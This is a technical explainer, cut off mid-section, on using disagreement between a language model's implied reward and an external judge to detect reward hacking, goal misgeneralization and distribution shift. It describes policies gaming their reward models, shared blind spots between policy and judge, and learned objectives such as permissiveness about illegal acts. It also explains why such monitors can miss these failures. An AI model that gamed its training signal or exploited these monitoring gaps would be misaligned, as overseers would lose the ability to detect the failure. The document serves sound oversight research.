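# Disagreement between a policy's implied preferences and an external judge as a warning signal

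## The basic idea and the terms it rests on

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training on human preferences makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response people preferred, so its probabilities amount to a ranking. The trained model is usually called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. An *external judge* is any scorer separate from the policy, such as a second model, a rule-based checker or a person. The judge can rank the same responses, and the two rankings will sometimes differ. Some researchers treat the difference as a possible warning sign. It might mean that the policy has learned to exploit its training signal, that it has learned the wrong goal, or that it is receiving inputs unlike those it was trained on.

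*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases that show both the promise and the difficulty of using this disagreement as a warning. The policy was Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on safety data covering seven categories of harm. The judge was a smaller Pythia model trained to score responses, using data on eight categories, only one of which overlapped with the policy's seven. One prompt was a request for ways to groom victims for trafficking. The policy assigned a compliant, harmful answer a log-probability of −261.5, which is high for a long passage (unlikely responses had log-probabilities of −412 and −462 under the same policy). The judge correctly gave the answer a low score, −1.95; its training data, unlike the policy's, had included trafficking.

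Another prompt asked how to trick foreigners into military training and send them to war without their consent. The policy's answer advised telling recruits everything and obtaining their consent. This answer also had a high log-probability (−288.25) and a low judge score (−3.69), but here the judge was wrong. Neither model had trained on that category of harm, and Liu and colleagues suspect that some irrelevant feature of the text affected the judge's score. The combination of a high log-probability and a low judge score therefore marked a real failure in one case and a false alarm in the other. Both cases come from a policy that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the stage at which most of the problems described below begin.

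### How a policy learns from preferences

The standard recipe comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. One neural network learned to predict the answers, and a second network, the policy, learned to maximize the predicted score. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did. With language models, people compare two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips, and the network that predicts their choices is called the *reward model*.

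To turn choices into scores, the reward model relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It says that the chance of a person preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the *margin*, the difference between their scores r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A score margin of zero gives a response an even chance of being preferred, a margin of one about 73%, and a margin of three about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula assumes a good deal of noise. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) point out in *Sail into the Headwind* that at a margin of one, the worse response still wins about 27% of comparisons.

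The formula uses only the differences between scores, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), points out. Adding ten to every score for a given prompt would change no prediction. A raw score therefore has no natural zero and cannot be compared directly with a log-probability. Within a single prompt, one can compare how two scorers rank the responses, or compare their margins after putting both on a common scale. For the same reason, the −3.69 in the recruitment case does not mean that the judge found that answer worse than the trafficking one.

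The last step trains the policy to maximize

average r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where x is the prompt, y is a response that the policy generates, and the *reference model* is the model that the policy started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. It is a price for moving away from the starting point, and β sets how steep the price is. The price matters because the reward model has errors. If it overrates a response by an amount δ, a fully optimized policy multiplies that response's odds against the others by exp(δ/β). With δ = 1, that is a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has the general result: as the penalty weakens, the influence of the flawed reward grows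 exponentially. The same relation lets one work backwards from the finished policy to an *implied reward*, which is β times the log of the probability ratio.

In some pipelines a language model supplies the comparisons instead of people, and in others a checker such as a set of unit tests replaces the reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that each choice only moves the errors somewhere else. A policy trained on another model's verdicts inherits that model's blind spots, and a checker that looks only at final answers can't detect errors in the reasoning behind them.

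### Three failures

*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the measure used in training while failing at what the measure was meant to represent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because the reward model associates length with quality. Wang and colleagues describe how reward hacking usually develops. Early in training, a higher score tends to mean a better response. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length or a confident tone dominate the score.

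The penalty for leaving the reference model does not always prevent this. Rashidinejad and Tian studied a toy problem with three possible responses and several methods that fit the policy directly to comparisons. The data covered the best response well but barely covered a bad one. If the bad response won its one comparison by chance, the policy gave it far too much weight. With a probability of at least about 10%, the loss was more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Reward hacking of this kind can occur while the policy stays close to where it started, so a team that watches only the distance from the reference model could miss it. This is a reason to use a second scorer.

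*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a policy competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. If every user in the training data who stated an opinion was right, a policy that tells the truth and a policy that agrees with the user would earn identical rewards. Their behavior would differ only when a user stated a mistaken opinion. As *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) stresses, this can happen even when every reward given in training was correct. Wang and colleagues list the term among the near-synonyms of reward hacking, but the distinction matters when choosing a judge. After reward hacking, the reward model used in training is the one scorer sure to give the result a high score, whereas after goal misgeneralization it may still be sound and could detect the failure if someone ran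 it on the right inputs.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or responses a model encounters now and those it encountered in training, as when a model trained on school arithmetic is given olympiad problems. Shift can degrade the judge as well as the policy. In their survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues find that many reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. A disagreement that appears after deployment may therefore be due more to the judge than to the policy.

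### Committees and ensembles

In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed using disagreement between learners to reduce the number of labels needed for training, in *Query by Committee*. Their method trains several learners on the same examples, finds an input that half of them class as positive and half as negative, and asks a teacher to label it.

They illustrate it with the game of high-low, in which a threshold lies hidden somewhere between 0 and 1 and each question reveals whether a chosen number is above or below it. Numbers picked at random soon fall outside the interval still in doubt and give no information, so the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of questions. Halving the interval each time yields one bit of information per question, and the error falls exponentially. In harder problems nobody can compute the midpoint, but a question that splits the committee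 is a workable substitute. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) analyses a committee of two, the case closest to one policy and one judge, and proves the same exponential decline, provided the information gained per question stays above some positive floor.

These results do not carry over directly to an alarm. The committee's disagreement was used to choose a question for a teacher to answer, whereas an alarm has to be informative before anyone has checked the case. Seung and colleagues also assumed that some setting of the learner's weights reproduces the teacher perfectly, which is not guaranteed with noisy human preferences. Christiano and colleagues tried a version of the method on preferences, asking people about the pairs of clips on which several reward predictors differed most. They called it "a crude approximation" and found that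 it made performance worse on some tasks.

The other precursor uses disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, which is closer to a warning signal. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained an *ensemble*, a set of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random points, and averaged the networks' predictions. They recommend five networks by default. An ensemble trained on pictures of handwritten digits gave confident predictions on new digits. On pictures of letters, which were not in its training data, the averaged predictions spread out over many digits, and adding networks spread them further. But the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and their agreement concealed that they were all wrong, since no digit was the right answer.

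### What a disagreement rate can show

The letter I is an instance of *shared error*, a case that both scorers get wrong in the same way. For a choice between two responses one can work out exactly how much shared error matters. Suppose that one response to each prompt really is better, and that the policy and the judge each rank one of the two higher. If both are right, they agree. If exactly one is wrong, they disagree. If both are wrong, they agree again, because there is only one wrong response to choose. Write e_p for the policy's error rate, e_j for the judge's, and c for the rate at which both are wrong. The policy alone is wrong at the rate e_p − c and the judge alone at the rate e_j − c, so the disagreement rate is

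d = e_p + e_j − 2c

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) derives the same relation in terms of agreement. Suppose a policy is wrong on 20% of pairs and a judge is wrong on 25%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5% of pairs (c = 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05) and they disagree on 35% (d = 0.35). If their errors overlap more, so that both are wrong on 15% of pairs (c = 0.15), they disagree on 15% (d = 0.15).

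| Out of 100 pairs | Independent errors (c = 0.05) | Overlapping errors (c = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 70 |
| Only the policy wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Only the judge wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Disagreements | 35 | 15 |

Neither scorer is more accurate in the right-hand column, but the disagreement rate has fallen by more than half. Disagreement now exposes only 5 of the policy's 20 errors, down from 15, so a team watching only the disagreement rate might mistake the drop for an improvement. With these two error rates, d could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45, depending on how much the two scorers' errors overlap.

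d is also not a safe estimate of how often the policy is wrong. A short proof in *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) shows that d is too low whenever the policy shares more than half of the judge's errors. In the right-hand column, the policy shares 15 of the judge's 25 errors, and d is 15% while the policy's true error rate is 20%.

Training alone can produce this overlap. Suppose the judge is the reward model used to train the policy, and optimization makes the policy's mistakes match the judge's until e_p, e_j and c all equal 0.25. Disagreement is then zero, even though the policy's error rate has risen from 20% to 25%. Wang and colleagues describe a milder form of this, in which policies and their evaluators adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots.

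*Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit as a ceiling on detection. A disagreement check can find only the cases in which exactly one scorer errs, out of all those in which at least one does. In the example, that is 35 of 40 cases with independent errors and 15 of 30 with overlapping errors. The ceiling applies when each scorer only picks one of two responses. With more than two responses, both scorers can be wrong and still disagree, and margins carry information that a simple choice leaves out.

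An observed disagreement rate gives one equation with three unknowns, so finding them requires more information or assumptions. Platanios and colleagues showed that agreement rates among three scorers are enough to recover every error rate, provided that each scorer does better than chance and their errors are independent. Because errors are not independent in most practical applications, they also proposed choosing the solution with the least dependence between errors. In their experiments, the resulting estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates, but this method still assumes that the errors overlap little. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues make a related assumption when they treat agreement between policy and judge as low-risk, because they start from a strong base model and take its behaviour to be generally trustworthy.

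The direct remedy is to have people check some of the cases on which the scorers agree. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, reports such an audit. The label generator and a panel of language models agreed on 88.9% of items. Experts checked 400 of these and found an overall error rate of about 2.4%, against an estimated 66.8% among the contested items. Disagreement was thus a very good guide to where the errors were, but there were so many agreed items that they still contained over a fifth of all errors. An earlier accuracy figure of 92.6% had counted none of the errors among the agreed items.

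A useful warning signal has to flag real failures, avoid false alarms, and come early enough to act on. Disagreement meets this standard only moderately well, even in the favourable column of the table. There it catches three quarters of the policy's errors, but 20 of the 35 flagged pairs are false alarms, in which the policy was right and the judge wrong. To be early enough, a warning during training has to come while engineers can still return to an earlier version of the model, and a warning after deployment has to come before many users have acted on the bad responses.

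## Reading a policy's preferences from its probabilities

Comparing a policy with a judge requires a ranking of responses from each. The policy's ranking has to be inferred from its probabilities or from some other trace that training has left in it. The usual choice is the implied reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this quantity in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and their derivation explains what it measures.

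### Deriving the implied reward

For a single prompt x, the training objective is a sum over all possible responses y:

Σ π(y|x) × [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. Suppose for now that the policy can be any probability distribution at all. Take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each one by exp(r/β), and divide by the total so that they sum to one again:

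π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total used for the rescaling. The objective then simplifies to β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

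Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the β log Z(x) term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference, so four log-probabilities (two responses, each under two models) are enough to predict which response is preferred and how strongly.

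Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model can be written in this form after adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. The form can therefore represent any ranking of a prompt's responses. Like a reward model's scores, though, implied rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits a policy's implied reward to human preferences without a separate reward model. It puts the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts people's recorded choices. The more wrongly the implied reward currently orders a pair of responses, the more that pair influences the update.

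### A worked example

Take β = 0.1 and two responses to one prompt.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −60 | −45 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −72 | −47 |
| Log-ratio | 12 | 2 |
| Implied reward (β × log-ratio) | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The implied margin is 1.0, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 73% preference for response 1, even though the policy is about 3.3 million times (e¹⁵) more likely to produce response 2. The implied reward measures how training changed the probabilities relative to the reference model. Under that model, response 2 was about 72 billion times (e²⁵) more likely than response 1, and training cut that ratio by a factor of about 22,000. Response 2 might be a short stock reply that any language model produces easily, and response 1 a careful explanation that training has made more likely.

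The calculation takes little compute because each model processes the finished response only once. The log-probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words) add up to its total log-probability. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) likewise writes the log-ratio as a sum of differences, one for each token given the text before it. An engineer can therefore see which tokens a preference comes from. If a single token contributes 10 of the 12 units for response 1, the preference may reflect that token rather than the response as a whole.

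β affects the size of a margin but never the order. The same log-probabilities give a margin of 5 and a preference of 99% with β = 0.5, but a margin of 0.3 and a preference of 57% with β = 0.03. Any score that combines implied margins with a judge's margins therefore also depends on β.

DPO can also lower the probability of a preferred response, as long as it lowers that of the rejected response more. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites earlier work that shows this. When this happens, the implied rewards of both responses are negative, and only the difference between them carries information.

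### What the log-ratio means away from the optimum

The implied reward equals the training reward (up to the prompt constant) only if the policy is at the optimum and can represent any distribution. In practice, training usually stops short of the optimum. A language model also has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

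Gopalan and colleagues give an example where this goes badly, with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Their policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses weights of e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start θ is zero, so all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, so no setting can favor both over response 3. If nearly all the comparisons in the data are between responses 1 and 3, DPO raises θ because response 1 usually wins, which lowers the probability of response 2, the best of the three. The trained policy ranks response 1 above response 2 and earns a lower average reward than before training. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons generated from the true rewards, so this failure doesn't require mislabeled data. More generally, they show that DPO finds the implied reward closest to the true one among those the model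 can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

This failure is less troubling when the implied reward is used as a warning signal. The implied reward is a poor guide here to what the preference data contained, but it correctly records that training moved the policy from response 2 towards response 1, and an accurate judge would rightly disagree with that ranking.

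The same interpretation extends to policies that never went through DPO. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines an implicit reward for any policy, provided that the policy gives no probability to responses that the reference model rules out entirely. By construction, the policy is the exact optimum for that reward. Other work uses the log-ratio in a similar spirit:

- *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) treats the log-ratio between a model trained to reason at length and its untrained version as a record of how training shifted its behavior. It adds that shift to the outputs of another model.
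- *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers policies whose reward comes from an automatic check of correctness. It averages the log-ratio over verified correct answers to measure how far training has raised them.
- *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, is a special case of learning an implicit reward, though one that lacks the KL term.

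For such policies, the log-ratio is a less reliable record of preferences. If training used no KL penalty, there is no β to multiply by, and only the order of responses within a prompt is meaningful. Some of the shift may also reflect a new format or vocabulary. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) computes the log-ratio between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, neither of which was the starting point for the other, to find what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The log-ratio can be computed for any such pair, so its existence is not evidence that anyone trained a preference into the model.

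That paper also found that very unlikely tokens distort the raw log-ratio, and it used a weighted version instead. For example, a token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion adds 6.9 to the log-ratio, while one that rises from 1% to 99% adds only 4.6. Scoring responses that the policy generated should reduce this problem, because the policy rarely picks such unlikely tokens. Responses from another model or a person may contain many of them.

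Measuring the implied reward against a reference model also hides tendencies that training leaves unchanged. If training changes nothing, the implied reward is zero for every response. So if a model learned a bad habit from its original training text and preference training did not change it, the implied reward would show no preference for the habit, however often the policy repeated it.

### Other readings and what they need

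| Reading | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Implied reward | Token probabilities from the policy and its reference model, and β for the size of margins | A score for any response, comparable within a prompt |
| Raw log-probability | Token probabilities from the policy | How likely the policy is to produce the response |
| Judging prompt | Permission to send the policy a prompt | A verdict in words or a score |
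| Probe | The policy's internal activations and labeled examples | An estimate of the feedback that the text would have earned |
| Inferred objectives | Saved checkpoints, the training reward and other language models | A weighted list of objectives in plain language |

The trafficking and recruitment cases use raw log-probability. It would show the bad habit that the implied reward does not, because it reflects everything the policy tends to produce, whatever the origin. But it also falls with every added token, so it favors short and predictable text, and in the worked example it ranks response 2 first.

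A policy can rank a kind of response highly and still fail to produce it. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a graph. The preferred route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected route was not. On new graphs, the implied reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of pairs. Yet the policy generated no correct cycles, even for the graphs it had trained on.

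They also proved that this is possible in general. A policy can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is again about 22,000, so if the reference model gave correct responses a total probability of one in a trillion, they could still be too rare for users to see. A monitor that applied the implied reward only to prepared pairs could therefore show perfect agreement with a sound judge while every answer users received was wrong, so it must also include responses that the policy generates.

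The easiest method is to ask the policy to judge the responses, which works even when a company offers access only to a model's text. But the verdict is itself a response, and training may have shaped it separately from the behavior being examined. Razin and colleagues tested a version that asks the model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. After training on preferences, this scorer behaved much like an ordinary reward model, which suggests that asking the policy for a verdict is more like using a second judge than reading the policy's output probabilities.

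#### Probes on activations

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of a text from *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes the text. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used probes to look for traces of the feedback that had shaped a model. They took the five layers that training had changed most and ran their activations through sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features. They trained the probes on sets of texts that differed in only one respect, such as whether they called a film great, okay or awful.

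Four small models, with 70 million to 2 billion parameters, went through DPO for helpfulness or, deliberately, for toxicity. Probes on these models distinguished text that training favored from text that it disfavored with at least 99.8% accuracy. The probes did much worse at recovering graded rewards. Three of the models, none larger than 160 million parameters, learned to write positive film reviews for a reward based on sentiment ratings of individual words. The rank correlation between the probes' estimates and the true ratings (Kendall's tau, for which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) was only 0.02 to 0.09. The probes could hardly order words by strength, though they usually got the sign right, for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. One exception was "precious", which a probe rated at −0.81 when its true rating was 2.7.

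The graded result is more relevant to an alarm, which often has to rank responses that all look fairly good. The near-perfect figure could also come from a probe that detects the topic rather than the preference, because language models represent sentiment and toxicity whether or not anyone has trained them to prefer either. The baseline for the graded task was an untrained regression, but a probe on the model before preference training would have been a better test. Marks and colleagues checked some of the underlying features by switching off those that GPT-4 had linked to the task. The average reward fell in two of the three models (from 2.07 to 1.96 and from 1.95 to 1.69) and stayed the same in the third.

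#### Objectives inferred from behavior

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, infer a model's objectives from its responses and the training reward. Their system, Obj-Disco, builds a list of objectives one at a time. It selects prompts on which the current list explains the training reward worst. A language model then reads the responses that successive checkpoints gave to those prompts and describes how they changed. Obj-Disco picks the description that explains the largest share of the remaining reward. It adds that description to the list if a panel of language models can score it reliably and the scores follow a regular trend over training.

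To test the list, Chen and colleagues trained a new policy on the discovered objectives and scored it with the original reward. It consistently earned over 90% of what the original policy earned. In a human study, participants saw a response from the original policy and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the one from Obj-Disco's policy modestly more often than the one from the untrained base model (35.6% of the time versus 20.6%).

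The most relevant test used a public reward model for helpfulness that also rewarded some bad behavior. Obj-Disco listed at least one misaligned objective, such as greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts, in 58.8% of 34 runs. A hand-written list of 15 candidates did so in 44.1% of runs, and asking a language model to suggest objectives from a sample of responses never did. Obj-Disco missed the problem in the remaining runs. A policy can earn over 90% of the reward without the misaligned objective, because that objective may carry little weight. In one published run its weight was 0.08, compared with 0.27 for longer responses.

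Obj-Disco also explains only the training reward. It cannot distinguish between two goals that earned the same reward in training, so it could miss goal misgeneralization.

### How well the implied reward ranks responses

The implied reward remains the most convenient way to read a policy's preferences, since it needs no extra training and can be computed for any response. Whether it tracks quality has to be tested. The natural comparison is with an *explicit* reward model, which is a language model with an added layer that converts its internal representation of the whole response into a single score.

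Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference data, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the same source as the training data, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with the explicit models ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit models were ahead in over 90% of experiments. The implicit models' accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most. They were also less accurate when only the prompts changed (from Reddit posts to news articles) and when only the responses changed (the same prompts answered by a different model).

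The gap affected training too. When each kind of scorer labeled new data for two more rounds of DPO, the policy trained on explicit scores won 13.9% of length-corrected comparisons with GPT-4, and the one trained on implicit scores won 11.1%. *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of reward models on diverse preferences, reports a wider gap. The implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO averaged 55.4, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit model, averaged 70.0. These two models were trained on different data, so the difference is not due to the type of scorer alone.

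Razin and colleagues wanted to know what causes the gap. In their simplest experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with some statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which training was to prefer, and four that disagreed. They then trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same four language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers replaced the responses with paraphrases, the explicit reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%.

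Random guessing would have scored 50%. At 2%, the implied reward ranked the paraphrases in the wrong order almost every time, so an alarm that compared it with a sound judge would have gone off on nearly every pair.

Larger experiments, with six language models of up to 8 billion parameters, gave more mixed results. In the chat experiment, a change of wording meant paraphrasing the responses or translating them into French or Spanish, and a change of subject meant moving to mathematics and code. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly.

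| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Change of wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Change of subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Change of wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Change of subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, implicit reward models were almost ten points better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, both kinds were close to guessing on other subjects, so their equal performance there isn't evidence that either works well. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit reward models sometimes do better.

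These results partly conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who found the implicit kind less accurate on almost all data from other sources. But Lin's team mostly tested shifts between collections of chat, summaries and answers to questions, which may be closer to a change of wording than a move from chat to code is. For a monitor, this means that the implied reward's reliability depends on what has changed, and that its accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

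### Why a change of wording defeats it

Razin and colleagues traced the problem to how the two kinds of scorer learn. They considered a single training step on one pair, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and asked how it changes the score of some other response ȳ. To keep the formulas simple, they assumed that the network's internal representations stay fixed and that only the last layer learns. For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

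h(ȳ) · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻))

where h is the vector that represents a prompt and response inside the network, and the dot is the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The score of ȳ rises if its representation is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Since such representations tend to capture meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred response rises with it, even if the two share no words.

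The implied reward is a sum over tokens. Its formula compares every token of ȳ with every token of the training responses and gives each comparison a coefficient. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same, so learning carries over as intended. It can be negative when they differ, and tends to be when each token could easily have replaced the other, as with synonyms.

This happens because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a response is a single word and the reference model gives Yes 40%, No 30%, Sure 20% and Never 10%. Training on "Yes is better than No" multiplies the weight of Yes by e and divides the weight of No by e. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 73%, 7%, 13% and 7%. "Sure" and "Never" have lost the same fraction of their probability, about a third, although "Sure" means the same as the preferred answer and "Never" means the same as the rejected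 one. Their log-ratios are equal, so the implied reward ranks neither above the other, and further training on Yes and No will not separate them.

This is the idea behind the paper's theorem on unseen tokens, which assumes that the internal representations are fixed, every training response is one token long, and both kinds of reward model can fit the training data perfectly. Under these assumptions, an implicit reward model is right on exactly 50% of pairs of tokens that it never saw in training responses, counting a tie as half right, however long it trains and however good the representations are. An explicit reward model trained on the same data eventually ranks correctly every pair that the widest-margin dividing line through the training representations ranks correctly. In the experiment on agreement, that line was right for all the paraphrased pairs in models tuned to follow instructions,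 and for about 97% in the others.

The theorem predicts ties, whereas the experiment produced a reversal. Real responses have many tokens, and once the preferred and rejected responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text. A paraphrase of the preferred response then competes mainly with that response and loses probability to it, while a paraphrase of the rejected response gains some of the probability that the rejected response loses. The negative coefficients in the formula allow for this. Every parameter could change in the experiments, so the effect does not depend on the assumption of fixed representations.

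A workshop abstract, *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, argues that the gap arises because DPO has to learn to generate good answers, which is harder than telling good answers from bad ones and takes a larger model to fit. The experiment with graph routes counts against this explanation, since there the implied reward learned to recognize correct answers without the policy learning to generate any. The abstract also attributes the gap to large vocabularies and rare tokens, which is closer to Razin's account. It proposes dropping the step that forces the probabilities to sum to one. This may well give a better scorer, but the scores would no longer come from the probabilities the policy uses to sample its responses.

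Razin and colleagues also found that the gap persisted without the reference model, so switching to raw log-probability is unlikely to remove the sensitivity to wording. Rewording a flagged response and scoring it again is a more promising safeguard.

### When two readings of one model disagree

If a policy has a single, stable set of preferences, different ways of reading them should agree. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the open model Mistral-7B, using a *self-rewarding* procedure. The model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them through a judging prompt, and is then trained with DPO on pairs ranked by those scores. After each of three rounds, the model's implied reward and its judging prompt disagreed on 48% to 50% of the pairs it had just trained on, and on 50% to 52%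 of new pairs.

Random labels would also disagree with the implied reward about half the time, and the judging prompt seems to have been little better than random. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was only about 50%. The disagreement therefore reflects the weakness of this judging prompt more than the quality of the implied reward. Training results support this interpretation. Three rounds of training on labels from the implied reward raised the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.7% to 14.2%, while three rounds on labels from the judging prompt left it almost unchanged.

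Zhou and colleagues see two likely causes. The verdicts from earlier rounds may have been wrong, so that the implied reward was fitted to bad labels, and the procedure did not directly train the model to judge better. To fix this, they add a penalty whenever the two readings give different probabilities for the same pair and at least one is confident (above 70%). They also run DPO only on pairs where the readings agree. To make the judging prompt's verdicts less erratic, they average them over two wordings and both orders of the responses.

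Agreement between the two readings rose to a high level and kept rising over the three rounds. The win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with 15.9% for a model trained on labels from a strong external reward model. Repeating the last round without the penalty lowered the final win rate to 22.7%, and repeating it without the selection of pairs lowered it to 22.4%, so neither part alone explains the gain. On RewardBench, labels were more accurate for pairs on which both readings agreed than for either reading alone. This held even for models without the consistency training, which is some evidence that agreement between two readings is informative.

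After consistency training, agreement between the policy and the judge comes partly from the penalty, which rewards shared errors as much as shared right answers. To use disagreement as a warning, a team would need a judge that wasn't used in training.

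## Choosing a judge whose errors differ from the policy's

The reward model that trained the policy is the worst judge for detecting reward hacking, although it is the most convenient because the team already has it. At the optimum, the policy's implied reward equals the training reward apart from a constant for each prompt, so the policy and the reward model give every pair of responses the same margin, even where the reward model is wrong.

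Before training reaches the optimum, the gap between the policy's implied reward and the reward model's score measures how far training has progressed. Suppose the policy's probabilities are proportional to π_ref × exp(s × r/β), where r is the reward model's score and s rises from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the optimum. The implied reward is then s × r, plus the prompt constant. As soon as s is above zero, the policy ranks responses exactly as the reward model does, but its margins are too small by a fraction 1 − s. The gap therefore shrinks as optimization continues, even though reward hacking tends to get worse.

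Real training doesn't follow this path exactly, and a policy with too few parameters may never match its reward model, as in the example by Gopalan and colleagues. Even then, the remaining gap shows what training failed to fit, so it won't reveal a flaw in the reward that the policy learned well. A similar problem arises after DPO if the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the policy. If the people who made those comparisons favored confident answers, both the policy and the judge will probably favor them too.

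### Comparing two reward models

With a judge that played no part in training, the comparison is between two reward models, one of which happens to be stored in the policy's probabilities. Write the training reward as the true reward plus an error a, and the judge's score as the true reward plus an error b. If the policy is at the optimum and both scores are on a common scale, then for any two responses

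implied margin − judge's margin = Δa − Δb

where Δ means the difference between the two responses. The true reward has cancelled, so the gap depends only on the errors. If Δa and Δb each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the gap is 2σ²(1 − ρ). It is 2σ² for independent errors and only 0.2σ² at a correlation of 0.9.

How useful a judge is therefore depends heavily on whether separately trained scorers make different mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who studied ensembles of reward models, mainly to get a better training signal, and had to answer the same question.

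### The dispute over reward-model ensembles

In an early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built an ensemble of reward models from copies of one pretrained language model. Each copy had a new, randomly initialized final layer and learned from a different random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. When they used the ensemble's disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for training, the resulting reward model was no better than one trained on a random selection.

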